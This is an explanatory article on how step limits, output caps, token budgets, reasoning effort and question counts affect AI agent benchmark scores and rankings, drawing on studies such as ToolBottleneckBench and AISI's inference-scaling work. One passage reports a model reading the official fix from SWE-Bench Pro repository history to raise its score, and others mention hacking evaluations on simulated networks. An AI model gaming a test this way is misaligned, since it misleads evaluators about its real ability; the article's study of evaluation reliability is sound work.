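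A limit of 10 steps clearly lowers scores, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 8.7 steps on average for the tasks it solved. Raising the limit above 30 steps changes almost nothing. EuroLLM reached the limit in more than half its runs, yet 20 more steps raised its score by only 1.1 points. Agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits. These steps are also expensive, because a run of 50 steps involves about 2.7 times as much reading as one of 30 if the history grows evenly and the model rereads all of it at each step. Raising the limit therefore adds the most cost for the models that get stuck most often, and those models gained little from it on WorldBench.

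These six models rank in the same order at every limit, but most of their scores are far apart. The rerun left out GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, which scored 48.8 and 48.0 at 30 steps, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 reached the limit in 17% of its runs, as often as GPT-4o, which gained 0.9 points from the higher limit. The same gain would put GPT-5 at 49.7, just ahead of Gemini. So a limit of 30 steps separates strong models from weak ones on WorldBench, but it may not show which model is best.

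Scores on EpiBench level off even earlier. When Dong and colleagues raised the limit from 5 tool calls to 10, success rose and far fewer runs failed because they hit the limit. Raising it again to 15 brought little or no further gain. An episode counts as a success only if the agent answers every question in the chain correctly, so hitting the limit on one question can make the whole episode fail. The same limit also restricts some models more than others. In successful episodes, GPT-5.2 used 1.3 times the minimum number of tool calls, while Grok 4.1 used about three times the minimum.

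Search agents can need many more calls. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes a document for each query, so they could control how reliable the search results were. They gave 12 systems up to 100 searches per question, then recalculated the results as if the limit had been lower. The ranking by correct answers became reasonably stable only at about 50 searches, and systems set to high reasoning effort kept improving beyond that.

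Even 100 searches were too few for one of these systems. When all the documents were reliable, GPT-5-mini answered 71% of the questions correctly at low reasoning effort, 81% at medium and 63% at high. At high effort, it ran out of searches on 32% of the questions. In the runs that ended within the limit, it was right about 93% of the time, though this probably overstates its accuracy because those questions may have been easier than the rest. The 63% score reflects the search limit at least as much as the model's ability, so it is weak evidence that too much reasoning makes the model worse at research.

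The limit mattered most on SceneActBench. Zhao and colleagues scored saved states from longer runs to see how eleven model configurations would do with limits from 10 to 150 steps. As the limit increased, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the configurations changed order. In the main ranking, where limits range from 30 to 80 steps depending on the task, the best and worst configurations are 11.6 points apart, which is less than the smallest gain from raising the limit.

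Most of the gain came from one task, in which the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from. The average score on this task rose by 51.3 points, so it must have been at least 51.3 at 150 steps. At the official limit of 30 steps, the best configuration scored only 34.5. On another task, reproducing how doors and drawers move, scores changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points. Extra steps probably help more with finding the camera position because the agent can compare its own image with the photograph after every move and get a little closer each time. A WorldBench task typically requires two to five actions, and an agent that hasn't found them after 30 steps usually won't find them with more.

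Another SceneActBench result seems to contradict this, but it compares different models, so it doesn't show how the same model would score with a higher limit. Across the eleven configurations, those that used more of their allowed steps tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.68), possibly because good models need fewer steps. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came first using about a third of its allowance, though Claude Opus 4.6 came second using 83%.

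Scoring saved states, as SceneActBench does, is much cheaper than rerunning the benchmark at every limit, because one long run provides the results for all the shorter ones. This method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a lower limit. That is reasonable if the agent isn't told its limit, but an agent told it has only ten steps may well try to finish sooner.

### ToolBottleneckBench

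The most detailed evidence on how limits affect scores comes from ToolBottleneckBench, published in October 2026. Xu and colleagues tested 21 model configurations on artificial business tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. They kept each task the same and changed one difficulty at a time, for example the number of tools the agent could see. They also recorded which limit, if any, ended each failed run. The limits were the same for all models:

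- **Output:** 1,024 tokens per response, including reasoning for many of the models. A response that reaches this cap ends the run.
- **Total tokens:** 128,000 per run, counting everything the model reads and writes, including cached text.
- **Tool calls:** two more than the minimum the task requires.
- **Turns:** two more than the number of tool calls allowed.

Showing the agent 128 tools instead of 8 lowered the success rate by 12.3 points on average. The drop was concentrated in models that hit the output cap, so it may not show that a long list of tools confuses models. Of the 411 runs that hit the cap with 128 tools, 391 ended before the agent made a tool call. Among the cut-off first responses for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, 70% contained only reasoning.

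To test this explanation, the researchers ran the six configurations that hit the cap most often with both the original cap and one sixteen times as high (16,384 tokens). The longer tool list lowered these models' scores by 43.7 points with the original cap, but by only 2.7 with the higher one. For Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, the loss shrank from 62.8 points to 2.1. Results barely changed for two comparison models that had rarely or never hit the cap. Across all eight models, the higher cap also reduced the share of tasks on which two runs disagreed from 17.5% to 8.1%.

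An earlier test with a cap only four times as high would have led to the wrong conclusion that the cap hardly mattered. In the two models with heavy truncation, the average penalty fell only from 23.6 points to 21.3, but these models still hit the higher cap in 20% to 25% of their runs with 128 tools. When results barely change between two limits, the evaluator therefore also has to check that few runs still reach the higher limit before concluding that they have plateaued.

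The limit on total tokens had an even larger effect. In one set of tasks, each record points the agent to the next one, so the researchers could choose how many calls a task needs. Success rates were 91.2% for tasks with 2 calls, 87.5% for 6, 85.0% for 14 and 0% for 30. The typical run on the longest tasks used about 132,000 tokens for 20 calls. At that rate, 30 calls would take almost 200,000 tokens, far more than the 128,000 allowed. The researchers also had a simple program follow the pointers and make most of the calls. On a separate set of 30-call tasks, this raised the success rate from 0% to 96.6% and cut average use to about 21,000 tokens. The 0% success rate is therefore a result of the token limit and doesn't show that models lose track of the task after 14 calls.

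Of the failed runs, 91.5% ended at one of the limits or because the agent could no longer finish within them, and only 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues conclude that a score measures the model and its limits together. The experiments with the output cap support this well, but the 91.5% is easy to misread. It includes the 12.8% of failures in which the agent had wasted too many calls, which may well be the model's fault, and about a quarter of all failures come from the nearly impossible 30-call tasks. The limits were also unusually tight. On WorldBench, the step limit accounted for at most 43% of any model's failures. Large losses can also have other causes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer tool list, although it hit the output cap in only 0.7% of those runs.

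The study also shows how a limit can distort the diagnosis of a failure. Its grading program checks a list of requirements in order and reports the first one that the agent didn't meet. The program labelled 849 failures as tool-choice problems, but the agent had made no tool call in any of them, and in 838 it had reached the output cap first.

### Whether to blame the model or the test

As with output caps, counting a cut-off run as a failure is fair if users would face a similar limit or if the agent was making no progress. In one SceneActBench run, the agent reached the 80-step limit after 12 tool errors and 13 checks of its own work, without getting a single moving object right. In ToolBottleneckBench's 30-call tasks, by contrast, no agent that used tokens at the usual rate could succeed within the budget, so a zero on those tasks should count against the test.

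In most cases, it is less clear whether the limit caused the low scores. Suppose a benchmark cuts off a sixth of all runs, and most of these come from systems that rank low. Those systems may rank low because their runs ended early, or they may have been weak to begin with and worked without direction until they reached the limit. The counts alone fit both explanations. Choosing models with large context windows may not prevent early cutoffs. ToolBottleneckBench's limit on total tokens, for example, counts text again each time the model rereads it, so a run can reach the limit while its history is still short.

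A rerun at a higher limit can show whether low scores come from the model or from the limit. Before their reruns, WorldBench and ToolBottleneckBench both showed low scores and many cut-off runs. On WorldBench, the weak models constantly hit the step limit but gained almost nothing from more steps, so their low scores reflect the models. On ToolBottleneckBench, the higher limit almost completely removed what had looked like a serious weakness in six models.

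Even without a rerun, adding the share of cut-off runs to the score gives an upper bound on what a system would have scored without the limit, as it does for output caps. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 63% on DeepStress and ran out of searches in 32% of runs, so it could have scored at most 95%. For agents, though, the bound is often too loose to be useful. EuroLLM scored 10.8% on WorldBench and could have scored as high as 69% by this measure, but with 50 steps it scored 11.9%. A limit matters little for almost any purpose if few runs reach it, and it may matter little even when many do, if a higher limit doesn't help them. A limit can decide the ranking when systems have similar scores and some run out more often than others, as with the leading models on WorldBench and the effort settings of GPT-5-mini.

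Leaving the cut-off runs out of the score is no solution, since a system could then improve its score by never finishing difficult tasks. Rousseau and colleagues report running out of searches as an outcome of its own, separate from wrong answers and from admitting ignorance. They also propose a score that gives such runs partial credit:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − *ρ* for admitting ignorance or running out of searches
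- 0 for a wrong or unusable answer

Here *ρ* measures how reliable the documents were, from 0 to 1. Running out earns no credit if every document was good and full credit if none was. The idea is that an agent with only bad sources is right not to answer. Rankings by this score are informative with only about 10 searches per question, which would make the test much cheaper. But the rankings are stable partly because running out can earn credit. With the worst documents, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 although it answered only 27% of the questions correctly. An agent that searches until it reaches the limit hasn't recognised that its sources are bad, and the researchers suggest that it could get less credit than one that says so.

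Reruns need a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In a small ToolBottleneckBench trial with two models, Xu and colleagues repeated 65 failed runs. When they raised the output cap to 4,096 tokens, 27 runs (42%) succeeded, but 16 succeeded when they kept the original cap. Without the reruns at the original cap, an evaluator would have credited the higher cap with all 27 successes.

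## How scores change with the total token budget

ToolBottleneckBench allows 128,000 tokens per run, a small budget by the standards of 2026. Some evaluators now let an agent read and write 50 or 100 million tokens on a single task. Runs that long let them plot a capability curve, which shows the model's score at every budget up to the cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the cap has limited the score. A higher cap would have changed little if the curve has reached a plateau, where more tokens no longer raise the score noticeably.

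*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots such curves for seven benchmarks. Gains were large on some benchmarks and almost zero on others. The apparent size of a gain depends partly on what counts as a success and on the budget used as the starting point.

### The experiment

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times, for a total of 23,880 trajectories. The models work as agents with tools in TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), but have no tools in HealthBench (medical conversations) or Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions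 from many fields).

The researchers added existing AISI data from two hacking tests. Ten models attempted Cyber CTFs, a set of 71 separate challenges. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. In the main experiment, a single response could include up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

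Agents in the main experiment could also keep working after submitting an answer and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the attempts, the scaffold showed the agent whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the attempt after a fully correct one. In the other half, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. To avoid paying for endless repetition, a second model ended an attempt when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

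### How the curve works

For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if any of the submitted answers is correct and 0 if none is. (On HealthBench, *s*ᵢ is the best score of any answer.) Let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one attempt is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for a benchmark is the average over all *N* attempts:

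*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose three of four attempts first reach a correct answer after 200,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. One set of long runs provides the score for every lower cap, as on SceneActBench.

This curve can never fall, because an attempt still counts as a success if the agent finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore shows how many correct answers arrive late, but not how many the agent later replaces.

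### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically allow. Where published budgets vary, they used the upper end of the range as the baseline. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in the benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain |
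|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

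The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations across models. For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they are almost as large as the averages, so some models gained far more than 12 points and others very little.

The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 tasks. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two tasks. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have seen these public problems in training. Long runs plausibly help with hard mathematics, but this experiment can't show how much.

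The two large gains probably have different causes. On FrontierMath without feedback, letting agents submit more than one answer added only 5.3 points over the whole attempt. At least 6 of the 11.4 points must therefore come from agents whose first answer was correct but took more than a million tokens to reach. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents have no tools and can reason for at most 16,000 tokens per response, so they should almost always give their first answer well within 64,000 tokens. The gain there therefore comes almost entirely from submitting further answers.

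HealthBench's flat curve is weak evidence about what a model could do with 10 million tokens, because every attempt without feedback ended when the model began to repeat itself, before it had used them all. Repetition also ended more than 90% of the attempts without feedback on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and 66% on TerminalBench. A plateau in these results often means that the model had run out of new answers in this particular scaffold, and it might have done better in another.

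To decide whether a curve was still rising at the cap, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

They counted a curve as still rising if this came to at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, all ten on the Cyber CTFs and three of five on The Last Ones. But the standard is easy to meet. One point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points per doubling, so a model can meet it on TerminalBench with three late successes in 860 attempts.

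### Why the paper reports 1% and the blog 25%

In July 2026, AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks. Both can be right because the paper starts from larger budgets, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point most of the successes have already happened.

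The post and the paper probably also use different units. The post reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, while the paper's average gains there are about 12 points, so the post's percentages are most likely relative increases. Models scored about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the cap, so a relative gain of 25% would be a rise of about 13 points, from about 53%.

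The fairer starting point depends on the limits a tester sets. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any of its tasks. The median task gets 15 minutes. A tester who applies the standard time limits therefore stops most tasks much closer to the lower end of the range, although short tasks presumably need fewer tokens as well. On SWE-Bench Pro, some testers allow 50 turns and others 250. McFadyen and colleagues convert these limits to 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns use 34 times as many tokens, largely because the agent keeps rereading its history. Stopping at 50 turns probably lowers scores a good deal, while stopping at 250 hardly lowers them.

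### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one attempt (serial use) or split them between ten attempts of a million each (parallel use). If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of short attempts, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if a task takes 3 million tokens, only the long attempt can succeed.

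McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's cap, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts solved it.

| Benchmark | One attempt with the full budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
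| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a complete attempt is short. On the others, it helped only near the cap, once each attempt had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

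Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. They found that successful runs on the same task need similar numbers of tokens, so each task's success rate rises steeply around a particular budget, with hardly any successes below it and many above. Adding more short attempts doesn't help if they all end before this rise.

Ten attempts are also useful only to someone who can pick out the right one. METR researchers describe a case where this is easy in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the blog joelbkr. In RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, agents can usually see their score as they work. The score from a single attempt tends to level off over time, but the best score kept improving as the number of short attempts grew. A simple program could run these attempts one after another and keep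 the highest score.

HealthBench has no such live score outside the test, and its 28-point gain is also doubtful because the grading model, GPT-4o-mini, was noisy. Its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. This noise can inflate the result because only the best of ten attempts counts, and among ten equally good answers, the highest-scoring one is likely to be one that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise doesn't matter because the errors go equally in both directions, which would be right if they averaged the attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so right answers really did appear among the attempts there.

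### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

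A steady gain per doubling is what one would expect if every task has its own steep curve and the tasks' requirements are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling then brings another group of tasks within reach, and these tend to be the longer ones. In July, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the tokens used by the cheapest successful run, on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks. The relationship was roughly

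**tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*b*, with *b* between 0.7 and 1.0**

where *c* is a constant. A task that takes a human twice as long therefore costs an agent 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Under a fixed cap, short tasks still get a full attempt while long ones run out, so a failure on a long task may reflect the budget more than the agent. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a 10-million-token cap would have found no model able to do it.

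The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking. Using the successful run with the fewest tokens may also make the relationship look steeper than it is, because easy tasks have more successful runs, so one of them is more likely to have used unusually few. AISI's rule of thumb is even rougher: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. It implies a roughly thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour, while the formula allows at most a factor of 60.

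This relationship also affects how to interpret rising token use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes using more computation on the same task from taking on larger tasks that need more anyway. If *b* is at or below 1, a longer task needs no more tokens per hour of human work than a short one, so a higher cap for longer tasks doesn't mean agents have become less efficient.

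The long runs were cheaper than you might expect from their token counts. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token cap, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high under a very tight cap because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again as more money goes to stuck agents. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for judging whether an attack would be economical. But the hardest tasks may need a larger budget, and an institute that tests for dangerous abilities is mainly interested in those tasks.

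### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a set probability. AISI uses 80% for its hacking tasks. A token cap shortens the horizon because it cuts off long tasks first. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

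These increases are six- or sevenfold, for a budget 20 times as large. If tokens were the agents' only limit, the formula above would predict at least a 20-fold increase. The tight cap greatly understated what the models could do, but with 50 million tokens their own ability also limits how far they get.

The cap also changes how fast models appear to improve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the higher cap. Suppose the higher cap raises an older model's horizon from 20 minutes to 40 minutes, and a year-newer model's horizon from 2 hours to 14 hours. The horizon then grows sixfold over the year under the low cap, doubling every 4.6 months, and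 21-fold under the high cap, doubling every 2.7 months.

The exact figures are less certain than the direction, because they come only from hacking tasks and one year of frontier models provides few data points for fitting a trend. Still, a forecast based on horizons measured with a fixed low token cap will probably underestimate how fast models improve, and the error will grow as models get better at using long runs.

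### Whether the gains would appear in real use

Outside a test, usually nobody tells an agent whether its answer is right. Without this feedback, the gain from going beyond the usual token budget was almost the same as with it on FrontierMath and both software benchmarks, but about half as large on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent cannot check an answer itself. All the hacking data came from agents that learned when they had succeeded, but this is fairly realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

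A bigger problem is that any correct answer counts, even if the agent later abandons it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the attempts without feedback, using only the first or the last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. That can only be true of the last answer, because counting only the first would remove the 12.7 points that further answers had added there. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

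Best-of-many scoring can make an agent look much more dependable than it is. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents spent simulated workdays in an office, where they couldn't take back emails they had sent. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs, 68.2% on a single run and 50.0% in all three runs. The 50.0% figure is the most relevant for delegating office work. To judge whether a model could help a criminal, the 84.0% figure is more useful, because a criminal can often keep trying. AISI's Cyber CTFs avoided part of the problem by counting only the last submission of each attempt.

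### More reasoning is not the same as a larger budget

Results from the HAL leaderboard fit the view that reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy overall. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort, and o4-mini with low and high effort. The higher setting scored better in 15 of 36 comparisons and the same or worse in the other 21. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which would be evidence against larger budgets. That description is too strong, because the 21 comparisons include ties.

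For the Claude models, HAL's high setting also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed per response. More importantly, effort influences how much the model thinks before each step, while the total budget limits how many steps it can take. An agent could gain nothing from thinking longer about each command and still need 10 million tokens to finish the task.

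Results for newer models are more favourable to higher effort, but still mixed. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* and found that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed some that lower effort had solved. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, falling from 76 to 73 of 89. They ran each agent task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such losses about as often as chance would, so there is little sign that higher effort itself caused them. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

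Sun and colleagues also found that a model can raise its score by finding the official fix instead of solving the problem. The original SWE-Bench Pro containers include each software project's history, which sometimes contains the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A larger token budget also gives an agent more time to find the fix, so scores that rise with the budget on the original containers may partly reflect better searching.

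More reasoning can lower scores when another limit is tight. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that going from low to high reasoning effort helped five of ten models, left four unchanged and hurt one. That model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, and it hit the 20-step cap in 91.9% of its failed rounds. In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents play a video game that continues while they think. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort and 6 at high effort. The difference is small and the study doesn't isolate the effect of delay, but none of the models completed more tasks at high effort than at low.

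The benefit also depends on what the task demands. In CoworkerBench, higher effort led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back, such as promising a customer something without approval.

### Newer models and larger budgets

AISI's July post says that newer models turn extra computation into larger gains than older ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an August 2026 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in the gain per token. In its data, performance plateaus for models from every release period, but at larger budgets for those from later periods. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the detailed results from McFadyen and colleagues, the curves clearly get steeper with newer models on the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench,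 but hardly or not at all on the other three benchmarks they compared. Under either finding, a token cap that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

Much of the improvement came from solving tasks that earlier models couldn't. Between the oldest and the newest model, the share of tasks solved in at least two attempts rose by about 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the Cyber CTFs and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models sometimes needed fewer tokens as well. On the Cyber CTFs they could solve, the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, but on Humanity's Last Exam token use did not clearly fall.

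Newer models have since replaced all six models in the main experiment, and results on The Last Ones show how quickly such findings become outdated. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, and AISI also saw it solve a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved. By July, according to AISI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The LOLPlay and CoworkerBench tests of GPT-6 Astra and Astra 6.2 varied the effort setting, not the total budget, so they don't show where these models' scores level off as the budget grows.

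Budgets have continued to grow. AISI's July post mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving when given far more computation than they used on any task during training. If so, even a developer who knows how a model was trained can't tell in advance how large a budget its evaluation needs.

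Some frontier evaluations take hundreds of millions of tokens, AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports, so evaluators have a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to estimate scores at large token budgets. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at a million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But the short runs couldn't reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those late successes are the main reason to do the long runs.

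## Fewer questions and fewer repeats

An evaluator can run fewer attempts instead of shortening each one. This makes the score less precise, but the evaluator can calculate by how much.

### How precise a small test is

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

**√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)**

The standard error of a 50% score is 7.1 percentage points on a test of 50 questions and 2.2 points on a test of 500. The 95% margin of error is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on the smaller test is compatible with a true score from 36% to 64%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

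Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. A hard question then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · *r* · SE_A · SE_B)

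The table shows the smallest true difference, equal to 2.8 standard errors, that a test would find 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Both models score about 50%, and *r* is 0.5 when they share questions and zero when they don't.

| Questions per model | Standard error of one score | Detectable difference, separate questions | Detectable difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
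| 50 | 7.1 | 28.0 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, testing both on the same questions halves the number of questions needed. This correlation seems realistic, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for paired comparisons on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, which fits a correlation of roughly 0.5.

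Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. Because of an arithmetic error, the example uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and the correct figure is 727. But Miller also assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, as in the table, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,200 questions.

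The formula for the standard error also assumes the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller took this into account, the standard error tripled, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Caching makes it cheap to ask many questions about one long document, but each additional question adds less information than a question about a new document would.

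Many evaluators underestimate these errors or don't report them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one recent study found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Choosing which questions to keep

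The simplest method is to draw questions at random, perhaps with an equal number from each subject. Other methods use earlier models' results to find questions that represent many others. If the same models tend to succeed or fail on a group of questions, one question can stand for the whole group, and the evaluator weights it by the group's size.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each question and each model with a few numbers. In its basic form,

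**probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *b*))**

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* reflects the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance, and one two units better has an 88% chance. Once earlier results have provided *a* and *b* for every question, a new model's answers to a few questions are enough to estimate its *θ*, and the formula predicts the rest. In 2024, *tinyBenchmarks* used this approach on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. With 100 questions, the average error was under 2 points.

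Coarse-to-fine testing uses more computation on the models whose exact rank matters. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a procedure for HELM, called Flash-HELM. A new model first answers about 20 questions from each group of tasks. If it clearly ranks below the top 19, testing stops. Otherwise it continues to 50, 200 and 1,000 questions and finally to the full set, unless it proves clearly too weak for the next tier at any stage. On seven models that were not used to design it, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation, and commonly 100 times less.

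The method saves the most on weak models. A model that could rank first has to go through every stage, so the method saves little on a new frontier model. Perlitz and colleagues also found that even the full HELM couldn't reliably identify the best model, and that dropping whole datasets changed the rankings much more than dropping questions within them.

Small question sets work best when the models' scores are far apart. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how large the gap between two models must be for a small set to rank them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. This is an easier target than statistical significance, so the gaps are smaller than those in the table above. With 10 MMLU questions, the gap had to be 12.5 points for the tinyBenchmarks method and 20 for random sampling. With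 500 questions, it was 2 points for both. On most benchmarks, random sampling was competitive from about 250 questions. Among 32 models of the same small size, 51% of the pairwise comparisons were unlikely to be preserved with 25 questions, because so many of the models scored within 5 points of each other.

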